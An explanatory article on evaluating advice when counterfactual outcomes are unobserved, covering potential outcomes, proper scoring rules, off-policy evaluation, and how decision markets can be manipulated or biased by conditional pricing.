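# Evaluating recommendations when only the chosen action's outcome is observed

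## Why can advice not be scored like a forecast?

Evaluating a recommendation means asking whether it favoured the right action, which is hard because a decision maker can carry out only one of the available actions. Suppose a consultant advises a firm to enter the Polish market rather than the Spanish one, and the firm follows the advice and earns $4 million over the next three years. It might have earned $1 million or $7 million in Spain, and its accounts can't show which. The same would be true if it had lost money in Poland. Babichenko (2026) points out in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* that anyone defending a bad result can argue that the alternative would have turned out worse, and no observation can confirm or refute the claim.

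The outcomes of rejected options are also unknown when a doctor chooses between treatments, a government turns down its opposition's proposal, or someone asks an AI system which job to accept. The adviser may be a person, an AI system or a market whose prices guide the choice. The decision maker is whoever makes the choice.

### Potential outcomes, regret and the value of a policy

Statisticians describe this situation with potential outcomes. For each action *a*, Y(*a*) is the result the action would have in a given case, whether or not anyone takes it. The firm therefore has two potential outcomes, Y(Poland) and Y(Spain). If A is the action the firm takes, the outcome it observes is Y = Y(A), here Y(Poland). The counterfactual outcome, Y(Spain), stays unknown. The regret, which in a single case is the best potential outcome minus the one obtained, is therefore unknown too. It is $3 million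 if Spain would have brought $7 million, and zero if Spain would have brought $1 million.

In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Nobody can observe both potential outcomes of the same unit, so nobody can observe an action's effect on that unit. A pupil who spends fourth grade on a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend it on the old one. Holland's other example is a light switch. Most people's belief that they know both outcomes from flicking it and looking depends on the assumption that the light has not been flickering by itself.

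Holland described two ways around the problem. One is to assume sameness, for instance that a piece of laboratory equipment would respond today as it did yesterday. The other is to estimate an average over many units instead of the effect on a single unit, using some units to learn about one action and different units to learn about the alternative. Both rest on assumptions that usually can't be tested.

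*Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) disputes the word "fundamental" and calls the problem an artefact of positing two outcomes for every case when only one will ever exist. This dispute is about the best language for causation. It does little to help the firm's board, because the same paper holds that no data can reveal how effects vary from case to case without arbitrary assumptions.

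Averages are more tractable, and they are the usual target. A policy is a rule π that gives an action for each situation X, such as "enter the nearer market if the firm has fewer than 200 staff". (Some policies give probabilities of actions instead.) Its value is

V(π) = E[Y(π(X))],

which *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) glosses as the average outcome in a world where people follow the policy's recommendations. Regret carries over to policies too. Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, define a policy's regret as the gap between its value and the highest value that any permitted policy could reach, where budgets, fairness rules or the need for a simple checklist may limit what is permitted. Value and regret both involve potential outcomes that nobody recorded, so neither can simply be read off the books.

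### Why a weather forecast is easier

A forecaster who announces a 60% chance of rain will later see whether it rained, and the announcement doesn't affect the weather. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) base their account of policy decisions on the difference between predicting an outcome and knowing whether an action causes it. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a prediction of rain, while someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether rain dances cause rain.

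Some advice can be based on a forecast of something the advised action won't change, as advice to carry an umbrella is based on a forecast of rain. Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement for older Americans, which benefits only patients who live long enough to enjoy it. A good forecast of death within the year is therefore enough to justify advising some patients against surgery. Even in this example, they had to exclude deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused them.

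There is a mature theory for evaluating forecasts of events whose outcomes become known whatever anyone says. A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a reward or penalty to a forecast according to the outcome. The best-known one for yes-or-no events is the quadratic rule, or Brier score, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) attributes to a 1950 paper by Brier. The penalty is (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

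Take a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 0.6. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) works through the honest report: a penalty of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 with probability 0.6 and of (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 with probability 0.4, for an expected penalty of 0.24. Exaggerating to 0.9 raises that to 0.33. Retreating to a noncommittal 0.5 raises it to 0.25. In general, a forecaster who believes *q* and states *p* expects to pay

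*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²,

and only *p* = *q* makes the second term vanish. A rule with this property is strictly proper: the honest forecast, and no other, gives the best expected score. Plain properness is weaker. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, note that paying an expert $5 regardless of the outcome is proper, since honesty costs the expert nothing, but then neither does lying.

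Forecast scoring works just as well for AI forecasters. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, uses the Brier score to grade their predictions on prediction markets after the markets resolve. It uses this score instead of trading profit because an agent can raise its profit by betting heavily on near-certain events without predicting anything well.

Some business questions can also be scored like forecasts. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked language models, 346 managers and three MBA-trained investors to predict which of 30 live Kickstarter projects would raise the most money. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked about 79% of the pairs of projects correctly, compared with roughly 60% for the strongest human. These predictions could be scored because all 30 fundraising totals became public, whatever anyone had predicted.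 A backer who had put money into one project could look up the other 29 and calculate the regret. Advice is hard to score because the outcomes of the rejected options are usually not observed, not because it concerns a choice.

Chen and colleagues describe what changes when a prediction influences which outcome is observed. Suppose a company choosing between solar and wind energy asks an expert how likely each is to be profitable, and the expert says two-thirds for solar and two-fifths for wind. The company picks solar, so only the solar prediction can be checked. Because the expert's predictions influenced that choice, an expert paid for accuracy on the chosen option may earn more by lying.

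Comparing two advisers by their scores is also difficult. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that scores are directly comparable only over exactly the same set of situations, because some places and seasons are easier to predict than others. Two weather forecasters in one city face the same days, but if two consultants send their clients into different markets, the one with the better score may just have favoured the more predictable markets.

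### Three questions about one piece of advice

People who ask whether advice was good may mean one of three things. Was the prediction for the chosen action accurate? Was the chosen action better than the others? Did the decision maker do better with the adviser than they would have done alone?

Advice can be wrong or useless even when the forecast behind it is accurate. Suppose a consultant recommends Poland over Spain and predicts that Poland will bring in $4 million, and the firm earns exactly that. If Spain would have brought in $7 million, the recommendation was still wrong. And if the board had settled on Poland before it hired the consultant, the fee bought nothing, whichever market was better.

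Ordinary records provide direct evidence only about an adviser's accuracy. According to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), the critical question for AI recommendations is whether the adviser helped, but the selective labels problem makes this hard to answer because the decision itself determines which potential outcomes are observed. For example, a judge who detains a defendant before trial never learns what the defendant would have done if free.

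This invented example shows how little we can learn from a record about whether the chosen action was the better one. Two advisers work with different firms. Each firm chooses between two markets four times and always follows its adviser's recommendation. Profits are in millions of dollars.

| Decision | Observed profit, both firms | Profit the rejected market would have brought Adviser 1's firm | Profit the rejected market would have brought Adviser 2's firm |
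|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Second | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Third | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Fourth | 5 | 3 | 8 |

Adviser 1 always picked the better market and Adviser 2 always picked the worse one, but the accounts show the same four profits for each, averaging 4.5. Doing the opposite would have averaged 1.5 for Adviser 1 and 7.25 for Adviser 2, so following Adviser 2 cost the firm 2.75 per decision. Scoring the advisers' predictions may not help either, because both would get perfect marks if they had forecast each observed profit to the dollar.

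Babichenko proves that even a record longer than these four rows may not separate a good adviser from a bad one. In his example, a decision maker repeatedly chooses between a safe option that yields 2 and a risky one that yields either 1 or 3, while an adviser names the option they would take. He constructs two worlds that produce the same record in the long run. In one, the adviser knows everything the decision maker knows and more, and in the other the reverse is true. In both, the two agree on the safe option a third of the time and on the risky one another third (when it yields 3 in four cases out of five). In the remaining third, the decision maker chooses the safe option while the adviser recommends the risky one.

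The worlds differ in what the risky option would have paid during those disagreements. If the adviser is better informed, it would have paid 3 with probability 4/5, an average of 2.6, so taking the safe 2 was a mistake. If the decision maker is better informed, the probability is only 2/5 and the average 1.8, so taking the safe 2 was right. Because the decision maker played safe each time, nobody observes what the risky option would have paid, and even an infinitely long record would not reveal which world is the actual one.

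That proof assumes that both parties choose what they think is best, but people competing to pass a test behave differently. Babichenko also finds that when both choose at the same time, the right test can identify which is better informed, though the decisions made during the test are much worse.

### Propensity and overlap

Evaluation is still possible in many fields because people made different decisions in the past. A record helps evaluate an action that wasn't chosen only if someone else took that action in comparable circumstances.

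Suppose a consultancy has sent nine in ten of its mid-sized clients to Poland and one in ten to Spain. The logging policy is the past practice that produced these recorded decisions. An action's propensity is the probability that the logging policy takes it in a given situation, so for a mid-sized client the propensity is 0.9 for Poland and 0.1 for Spain. Now someone proposes sending all such clients to Spain and wants to know the value of doing so. This proposal is the target policy. Overlap is the condition that every action the target policy might take had a positive propensity in the recorded data. It holds here, although the evidence on Spain comes from only a tenth of the clients. If the consultancy had sent every mid-sized client to Poland, the propensity of Spain would be zero, overlap would fail, and more records of the same kind would add no evidence about Spain.

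In addition to overlap, *Set-Valued Policy Learning* requires that the choice of action be unrelated to the potential outcomes among cases that look alike in the data. If the consultancy picked Spain only for clients whose managers spoke Spanish, and did not record this, their results would make Spain look like a better choice than it is. Su, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *CAB*, describe the logs of search engines and recommender systems as partial, because they hold feedback only on the chosen action, and biased, because the old policy chose it. Methods to correct for this belong to off-policy evaluation, the estimation of a target policy's value from decisions made under another policy.

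The worst case occurs when an adviser always gives the same advice in the same situation and the decision maker always follows it. The recommended action then has a propensity of one, and every other action has a propensity of zero.

### Why strategic decisions are harder still

Search engines and recommender systems have terabytes of logs, but a firm choosing markets or a government choosing alliances has only a handful of decisions. Even if it learned after each choice which of two actions was better, it would need nearly 200 decisions before a standard statistical test could reliably distinguish an adviser who is right 60% of the time from one who guesses at random (at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference). At one major decision a year, collecting that many would take nearly two centuries.

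The obvious remedy is to pool decisions from elsewhere, but then someone has to decide which ones are comparable. Babichenko considers judging a government against similar countries or its own country's past, and notes that people will dispute which country or period is similar enough. Holland's assumption of sameness is plausible for laboratory equipment, but whether it holds for two market entries ten years apart, under different managers and exchange rates, is mostly a matter of opinion.

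Outcomes can also take a long time to arrive. Csaszar and colleagues say that nobody can validate strategic judgements until long after the choice, and Kickstarter suited their tournament partly because its campaigns close quickly. Babichenko assumes in his model that results arrive immediately, and he expects delays to make an outside observer's task harder.

When AI systems give everyday advice, even the outcome of the chosen action can be missing from the data. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined conversations in which people asked an AI system what to buy. In one, the user responded to hotel recommendations by objecting to the price and distance. The data contained no independently observed transactions and no later messages in which users reported buying anything after the advice.

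## What goes wrong when experts are paid for accuracy on the option that was chosen?

An obvious way to pay for predictions is to ask for one about each available action, watch how the chosen action turns out, and pay only for accuracy on that one. In *Policy Markets* (1996), the economist Robin Hanson proposed doing this with bets. Suppose voters want to know whether re-electing President Clinton would make war more likely. One market takes bets on war that the organisers cancel if Clinton loses, and a second takes bets that they cancel if he wins. The prices estimate the chance of war under Clinton and under anyone else, and voters can compare them before they choose. *Markets for Telling CEOs to Step Down* applies the same idea to a company's shares, with a separate market where trades count only if the chief executive leaves within a year.

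Hanson also described assets that avoid the paperwork of calling off bets. One pays $1 if Clinton wins and war follows, and another pays $1 if Clinton wins, whether or not war follows. If the first trades at 6 cents and the second at 60 cents, traders put the chance of war under Clinton at 6/60, or 10%.

A 1999 article by Hanson named this design the decision market. It has one prediction market for each action. The decision maker looks at the closing prices and chooses an action, and the organiser then settles the market for that action and cancels all the bets in the others. In *My Best Idea* (2026), Hanson says that organisations have started to try the idea only in the last few years. The design is appealing because anyone who thinks a price is wrong should be able to make money by correcting it. But a trader who corrects a price earns nothing if the bets in that market are cancelled,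 and the correction may change which action is chosen and therefore which bets are cancelled.

### A profitable lie about wind power

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The company runs a decision market and invests in whichever option is more likely to make a profit, according to the closing prices. When the last trader arrives, the prices are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. This trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3.

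The market pays each trader the score of their forecast minus the score of the forecast it replaced, so traders earn money only by improving the forecast. The score is a version of the quadratic rule and equals twice the probability stated for the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities.

An honest trader lowers the solar market's estimate to 1/3 and leaves the wind market's unchanged. Wind now has the higher estimate, so the company invests in it and the organiser cancels the solar market. The trader earns nothing, because solar was the only market they improved.

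A dishonest trader lowers the forecast chance of a profit from solar to 1/3 and falsely claims that wind has no chance, so the company invests in solar. The trader's solar forecast has an expected score of 5/9, compared with 1/3 for the forecast it replaced, so the trader expects to gain 2/9. The false claim about wind doesn't lower the trader's score because the organiser cancels that market. The company has a 1/3 chance of a profit instead of the 2/5 chance it would have had with wind. The trader knew that solar was a poor investment, but the market rewards that knowledge only if the company invests in solar anyway.

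The same thing can happen with a single expert and no market. Othman and Sandholm (2010), who first identified the problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, considered two actions with success chances of 0.5 and 0.25 and a decision maker who takes whichever action the expert rates higher. Suppose the expert receives 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Honesty leads to the first action and a payment of 1 + log 0.5, or about 0.70, whether it succeeds or fails. If the expert instead puts the first action's chance at 0.2 and tells the truth about the second, the decision maker takes the second. The expert now expects

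0.25 × (1 + log 0.25) + 0.75 × (1 + log 0.75) ≈ 0.756.

The lie pays because an action that will probably fail is easier to forecast than one that is as uncertain as a coin toss.

### Why no payment formula makes full honesty the best policy

Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule, including the logarithmic and quadratic rules, is strictly proper when the decision rule is deterministic, meaning that the same predictions always lead to the same action.

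To see why, suppose some formula did make honesty strictly best. Two experts, Ann and Ben, both give solar a 2/3 chance, but Ann gives wind 2/5 and Ben gives it 1/10. The company invests in solar after either report, so the payment can depend only on the report and solar's outcome. Since Ann and Ben agree about solar, they must agree about how much each report would earn on average. But if honesty is strictly best, Ann must expect her report to earn more than Ben's, and Ben must expect his to earn more than Ann's. They can't disagree about which report earns more if they agree about what each one earns, so no such formula exists.

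The argument works for any deterministic rule, because every such rule has a pair of reports that lead to the same action and give the same prediction for it but different predictions for another action. With just three possible values each for solar and wind, there are nine possible reports. A rule without such a pair could choose solar for at most one report per solar value and wind for at most one report per wind value. That covers at most six reports, leaving at least three with no action.

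As Chen and colleagues put it, experts have no incentive to be accurate about actions that nobody ever tests. One remedy is to give every action some chance of being chosen, but then the decision maker must sometimes take an action that looks worse.

### Settling for honesty about the best action

A decision maker may not mind false forecasts for the rejected actions, as long as the best action is still chosen and its forecast is true. Othman and Sandholm call a scoring rule quasi-strictly proper if honesty maximises the expert's expected pay, and any other report with the same expected pay still leads to the best action and states that action's true chance of success.

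Symmetric scoring rules, such as the Brier and logarithmic scores, fail even this weaker test. A rule is symmetric if it treats success and failure alike, so that forecasting a 90% chance of success before a success earns the same as forecasting a 10% chance before a failure. Under a strictly proper symmetric rule, an honest expert expects the same pay from an action with a 10% chance of success as from one with a 90% chance, and the least from one with an even chance. The expert would therefore prefer that the decision maker choose an action that is almost certain to fail over one with an even chance of success.

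Othman and Sandholm's solution is to pay more for success. If the expert states *p* for the chosen action, the payment is

*f*(*p*) = 1 − (*p* − 1)² if the action succeeds, and *g*(*p*) = −*p*² if it fails.

This is the Brier penalty with a bonus of 1 for success. An expert who believes that the chance is *q* expects

*q f*(*p*) + (1 − *q*) *g*(*p*) = *q*² − (*p* − *q*)².

The second term penalizes any misstatement. The first term grows with *q*, so the expert wants the decision maker to take the action most likely to succeed. If the two actions have success chances of 0.5 and 0.25, an honest expert now earns 0.25 on average, while one who steers the decision maker to the second action earns at most 0.0625 on average.

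The bonus stops working when several experts trade in a market. Each trader receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one, and the bonus for success cancels out because both scores include it. A trader who moves the chosen action's price from *p*₀ to *p* expects to earn (*p*₀ − *q*)² − (*p* − *q*)², which depends only on how much the forecast improved. Traders again want the decision maker to take whichever action the market had mispriced most.

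Suppose solar stands at 0.8, which is correct, and wind at 0.4, but the last trader knows that wind's true chance is 0.7. Raising wind to 0.7 earns nothing, because solar still leads and the organiser cancels the wind market. Raising it to 0.81 makes wind the winner, and the trader expects to earn 0.3² − 0.11², or about 0.078. This time the trader gains by overstating the inferior action instead of understating the better one. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites Othman and Sandholm's result as an example of why using such markets to make real decisions is hard.

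### Do traders lie in experiments?

These proofs assume a trader who calculates well and is sure of moving last. Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, tested how people trade in practice. They told online participants how many of the 100 balls in each of two urns were black, either 32 or 68. A computer without this information used the prices in two markets, one for each urn, to choose an urn from which to try to draw a black ball. In the first experiment, 398 people each traded alone for eight rounds under one of four decision rules.

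The researchers did a lot to encourage manipulation. They excluded the nearly half of applicants who failed a test on the rules, and they displayed expected payouts on the trading screen. On average, manipulation paid about five times as much as honest trading.

Some participants did manipulate. In rounds where lying could pay, the pricing errors in the two markets added up to 5.74 points more when the higher price decided the urn than when the computer drew from both urns and had no decision to make. When the higher price only made an urn more likely to be chosen, the excess was 5.83 points. In rounds where lying could not pay, neither rule made a significant difference. Over all rounds, the effect on decisions was small:

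| How the computer chose an urn | Worse urn had the higher price | Computer chose the worse urn |
|---|---|---|
| Drew from both | 17.4% | no choice |
| At random | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| Higher price more likely to win | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Higher price always won | 21.8% | 21.8% |

Ordinary bad trading did more damage than lying. Even when there was no decision to influence, the worse urn had the higher price about one time in six, although participants could see the contents of both urns on their screens. Manipulation added reassuringly little to these errors, but an experiment with such poor traders is not a demanding test of a theory about skilled ones.

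In the second experiment, 186 people traded in pairs. A second trader makes lying riskier because they can reverse the lie. In the solar and wind example, if someone raised the stated chance for wind back to 2/5, the company would invest in wind, and the trader who had claimed a zero chance would expect to lose 0.32. But stating 0.3 for wind is enough to make the company choose solar, and a trader who does this expects to lose only 0.02 if someone reverses it. Whoever reverses it also expects to earn only 0.02, so they have little incentive to do it.

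Teschner and colleagues' second experiment was too small to show that a second trader eliminates manipulation, as they conclude. They estimate the extra pricing error at −0.60 points with a standard error of 5.01, which is compatible with anything from about −10 to +9 points, including the 5.74 points they found for traders acting alone.

Higher stakes or more open markets could attract people who know both the subject and how to game a market. The American Civics Exchange, for example, awarded prizes according to prices at a monthly deadline. Its bets were not conditional on a decision, but traders soon began manipulating prices just before the deadline, and the exchange switched to a random closing time.

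A later laboratory study, *An Experimental Analysis of Information Aggregation in Decision Markets* (ElKashef, 2023), suggests that incentives do matter with several traders. ElKashef gave participants different pieces of private information and varied the decision rule. The markets combined the information, but how well depended on whether the rule rewarded honesty. With so few experiments, it is hard to say how common manipulation by neutral traders would be. Theory shows that it can be profitable, and there is no good evidence yet that competition reliably prevents it.

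### Traders who care about the decision

So far the traders have cared only about their trading profits, but real traders may also gain or lose from the decision. A company that sells solar panels, for example, could bet against wind to win the contract, even if it knows nothing about energy that other traders don't. If it succeeds, the organiser cancels those bets because wind wasn't chosen, and the company loses no money on them.

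*Collective Intelligence in Market-Based Social Decision Making* (Gimpel and Teschner, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment in which people with a stake in the decision manipulated prices and made the decisions worse. The usual practice still beat choosing at random, though other designs did better. In *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers made too little use of prices when manipulators were in the market, and when nobody was manipulating, suspicion alone led them to choose worse policies.

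The risk is greatest where anyone can put a proposal to the market and then trade on it. Some blockchain-based organisations keep a shared treasury and issue tokens whose value depends on how well the organisation does. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, an analysis on the Ethereum Research forum, examines a scheme in which traders price the token in two conditional markets, PASS and FAIL. A proposal goes through if the PASS price is at least 2% above the FAIL price. If the proposal fails, the PASS trades are cancelled, so a proposer who bought PASS tokens to push up the price loses only the cost of submitting the proposal.

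In one worked example, a proposer asks for $1 million for consulting that the organisation doesn't need. The payment would cut the token's value from $1.00 to $0.98, so the proposer has to buy PASS tokens at $1.02 and loses 4 cents on each. Other traders would have to sell 25 million tokens to wipe out the proposer's profit. If they sell only 10 million, the proposer loses $400,000 on the tokens but gets $1 million. Token holders who dislike the proposal may not sell, because they would lose their stake if it passed, and many would rather own part of a slightly poorer organisation than leave it. Letting outsiders bet against PASS tokens would help, but only if they were willing to risk the money.

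A proposer can also wait to see how much opposition there is before deciding whether to do the promised work. Suppose the organisation would pay $300,000 for a partnership that costs $180,000 to deliver. The proposer holds the PASS price at $1.02 by buying tokens that would be worth $0.99 if the work never happened, a loss of $0.03 each. If sceptics sell 4 million tokens, that loss would total $120,000, which is less than the cost of the work, so the proposer passes the proposal and skips the work. If they sell 10 million, the loss would be $300,000, so it is cheaper to do the work and justify the price.

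A vague proposal can deter sceptics from trading at all. A proposer asks for $750,000 for a trading arrangement with confidential terms that is actually worth $150,000. A sceptic who sells a million PASS tokens would make $26,000 if the deal is bad but lose $60,000 if the secret terms are excellent. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that the deal is bad expects to lose $8,400 by selling, so they don't sell.

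Threats work even when every price is accurate. A supplier of trading funds asks for a $500,000 grant worth $100,000 to the organisation, and threatens to withdraw its funds if the organisation refuses. The grant would reduce the token's value to $0.99, but withdrawing the funds would reduce it to $0.965, so the proposal passes without anyone manipulating the market. The analysis also describes proposals designed to exploit decision selection bias, where a conditional price differs from an action's causal effect because the choice depends on information not yet in the price.

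These figures are hypothetical, and they show that the schemes could be profitable, not how often anyone uses them. One reader replied that traders would lower the price by far more than an exploitative proposal's direct cost, because passing it would show that the organisation is easy to exploit. The reader gave the example of someone who asked a blockchain project, Kleros, for a job at above-market pay. The job might have cost token holders 1 or 2% of the token's value, but the reader would have priced the token 5 to 10% lower if the request passed. The author answered that many holders value their tokens at more than 10% above the market price, so they still wouldn't sell.

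The safeguards recommended in the analysis are enforceable contracts, a ban on vague proposals and a refusal to consider any proposal that comes with threats. Someone has to judge which proposals break these rules, and those reviewers could approve their own harmful proposals and block everyone else's.

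## Do conditional market prices show what a decision would cause?

Prices can mislead a decision maker even if every trader is honest and cares only about trading profits. A bet on an action counts only if the decision maker takes it, so traders price the outcome they expect in the cases where the action is taken, and those cases may be unusual.

Suppose the firm choosing between Poland and Spain asks traders to bet on its profit in each market. Everyone knows that Spain would bring $5 million. Poland would bring $6 million if demand is strong and $2 million if it is weak, and the two are equally likely, so Poland is worth $4 million on average. The board has ordered a confidential study and will enter Poland only if the study finds strong demand. An honest trader should price Poland at $6 million, because the organiser will cancel the Polish bets if demand is weak. Poland now looks $1 million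 better than Spain, but a board that trusted the price and entered Poland without the study would earn $1 million less on average than it would in Spain.

In the notation of potential outcomes, the price measures E[Y | A = Poland], the average profit in the cases where the firm enters Poland. The board needs E[Y(Poland)], the average profit if it entered whatever the study found. The $2 million gap is decision selection bias. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, traces it to a sequence of three steps: traders set prices, new information arrives, and the decision maker chooses in the light of it. ("Futarchy" is Hanson's word for government by decision market.)

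The information doesn't have to be a decision maker's secret. In *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, traders price the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States if Hillary Clinton becomes president. Whether Kim Jong-un still rules North Korea is what epidemiologists call a confounder. It affects both the election and the risk of an attack, so the price partly reflects what a Clinton victory would indicate about whether Kim is in power.

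### The two-coin market

In 2025 the blogger Dynomight described a bet on two coins that should produce the bias, and Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money forecasting site Manifold, set up the market. Under the rules, which Hanson quotes, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. A day before trading ends, everyone learns which way B lands. The organiser then flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin.

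Before the reveal, coin A is slightly more likely to land heads. But traders soon pushed coin B up to 90 cents, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article in Manifold's newsletter. Another user added derivative markets on both coins to try to close the gap, but this didn't work.

The refund explains the price. Let *c* be the chance that the organiser cancels B's market if B proves to be always tails, and assume that an always-heads B is sure to win. Someone who buys B at price *p* gains 1 − *p* with probability 0.59. They lose *p* only if B is always tails and the organiser flips it anyway, which has probability 0.41(1 − *c*). Otherwise they get their money back. They break even when

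0.59(1 − *p*) = 0.41(1 − *c*)*p*, or *p* = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41*c*).

With no chance of a refund, B is worth 59 cents. With a guaranteed refund, it is worth a full dollar because the buyer can't lose. A price of 90 cents implies that *c* = 0.84, so traders saw a 16% chance that the market would choose B even when everyone knew it would land tails. Hanson instead assumes that the market is equally likely to pick the wrong coin whichever kind B is, in which case a price of 90 cents implies an error rate of about 14%.

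The misleading price did no harm in this case because traders knew what B was before the market closed. In Dynomight's second design, the market can close before they find out. The organiser keeps B's nature secret at first and draws a number from 1 to 30 each day. If it is 1, trading ends and the organiser flips the coin with the higher price. If it is 2, the organiser reveals what B is. Any other number changes nothing.

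A 1 and a 2 are equally likely to come up first, so an always-tails B has a 50% chance of being exposed in time. Putting *c* = 0.5 into the formula gives a price of about 74 cents. If the 1 comes first, B's price is higher than A's and the organiser flips the worse coin.

That mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the refund could hide a much bigger one. Under the same rules, B's price would be higher than A's if B had more than a 43% chance of being always heads. At 45%, B's price would be 62 cents, and choosing B would lower the chance of heads by 15 percentage points.

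The Manifold article compares the example to gerrymandering, a real weakness of elections that takes some contrivance to produce. It objects that the traders knew the exact odds, that the truth about one option came out before the market closed, and that the market alone made the decision. Only the second condition is essential. In the Polish example the board decides, and traders can see without precise odds that a refund protects buyers against bad news. How much this weakness matters depends on how often news that could change the decision arrives after people have placed their bets, which is quite often for most real decisions.

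### Can better timing remove the bias?

Hanson agrees that both coin designs produce badly biased prices and that acting on them would be a mistake, but he thinks real decision markets can avoid the sequence of events that causes the problem. He proposes letting people who know what the decision maker knows trade, and having the decision maker announce the timing of the decision shortly beforehand, so that traders needn't worry about information that might come out later. In the Polish example, board members who had read the study would trade on it until Poland's price reached $6 million or fell to $2 million, and the board would then decide at once. The decision maker could also remove the bias by choosing at random, which is the costly remedy for dishonest trading.

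If nobody knows when the decision will come, Hanson suggests opening a market just before each possible moment, with "wait" as an extra option. This works for the second coin design. A bet on B in today's market counts only if the organiser flips B today, before any reveal, so B is worth 59 cents and A is correctly priced higher. Waiting is better than either. If the reveal is sure to come before the choice, waiting gives a 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60 = 0.836 chance of heads, because the organiser can switch to A if B is always tails. If there is an even chance that the choice comes first, waiting still gives about a 0.72 chance.

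Finding enough traders is difficult. Each possible decision date needs its own market, and the organiser cancels that day's bets on A and B whenever the decision is to wait. A trader may therefore have to work out the right price for B day after day without ever being paid.

Hanson's remedies also work less well when each trader knows something different and there is no obvious insider to invite. Prices can be biased even if they alone determine the decision and it is made as soon as trading stops. They depend on what the other traders know, so a trader can still learn something new from the decision.

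Suppose coin B is equally likely to be always heads or always tails, and each of three traders has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. Suppose also that the market works as intended and selects B only when at least two of the clues are favourable. A trader with an unfavourable clue thinks B has a 30% chance of landing heads. But this trader's bet counts only if the other two clues are both favourable, in which case the chance is 70%. The trader should therefore pay up to 70 cents for a contract they would otherwise value at 30. By the same reasoning, a trader with a favourable clue should pay about 81 cents instead of 70. If everyone bids this way, favourable and unfavourable clues lead to similar bids, and the market can no longer select B as reliably as the traders assumed.

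Traders who can watch each other's bids and revise their own may do better. If the price reflects all three clues before trading ends, the decision reveals nothing more and the bias disappears. So whether Hanson's remedies are enough depends on how much of what traders know is reflected in the closing price. A busy market in a large company's shares might reflect nearly all of it, but a market with a few dozen traders and a vague question probably wouldn't.

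### Can traders' beliefs create the bias?

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the bias can arise inside the market, so that letting insiders trade and putting the market in charge won't remove it. Its main example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The bull would make the country slightly worse off, and the government will build it only if traders expect higher national welfare with approval than with rejection. The argument goes as follows:

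1. Bets on welfare under approval count only if the market approves the bull.
2. Welfare depends far more on the economy than on the bull, and nobody is sure how the economy will do.
3. Traders believe that the market is more likely to approve the bull in good times, because a country in trouble wouldn't waste the money.
4. Approval is therefore a sign of good times, which raises the price of the approval contract.
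5. The higher price makes approval more likely, so the belief sustains itself.

Suppose welfare is 1 in good times and 0.5 in bad times, which are equally likely, and that the bull reduces it by 0.05. If the market approves the bull 70% of the time in good times and 30% of the time in bad ones, approval means a 70% chance of good times. The approval contract is then worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.80, and the rejection contract is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The bull wins by 0.15 despite doing 0.05 of harm. When the policy has the same effect τ in good times and bad, the essay's general formula reduces to

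price gap = (*W*_G − *W*_B) × [Pr(good times | approval) − Pr(good times | rejection)] + τ,

where *W*_G and *W*_B are welfare in good and bad times without the bull. Everything before τ is information about the economy and has nothing to do with what the bull would cause.

This part of the gap shrinks when traders agree about the economy. If they are all 95% sure of good times, it falls from 0.20 to about 0.04, and the bull loses. The bias is therefore worst when people are uncertain and know different things, which is when a market should be most useful. It can also cause good policies to be rejected. For example, traders may mark down a helpful bailout because adopting one suggests a crisis is coming.

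A sceptic who knows that the bull is harmful can't easily profit from correcting the prices. Buying the rejection contract pays off only if the market rejects the bull, which tends to happen in bad times, when the contract is worth little. Other traders benefit from the shared belief, because someone with private bad news about the economy can concentrate their money on the rejection market instead of tying up half of it in bets that the organiser will cancel. Economists call this kind of self-sustaining belief a sunspot equilibrium.

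The essay considers the reply that evidential decision theory, which some philosophers defend, justifies choosing by conditional prices. This theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. The essay argues that governments instead need to know what their policies will cause, as medical researchers do when they run randomised trials. It makes an exception for cryptocurrencies, where confidence may raise a token's price. If building the bull convinces people that a token will rise, and they buy it, the bull has helped raise the price.

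The step from the third premise to the fifth has a more serious problem. The model takes the 70% and 30% approval rates as given. But if the contracts always trade at 0.80 and 0.65, the market approves the bull every time, whether the economy is good or bad, so approval gives no information about the economy. The approval contract is then worth 0.70 and the rejection contract 0.75, so the market should reject the bull.

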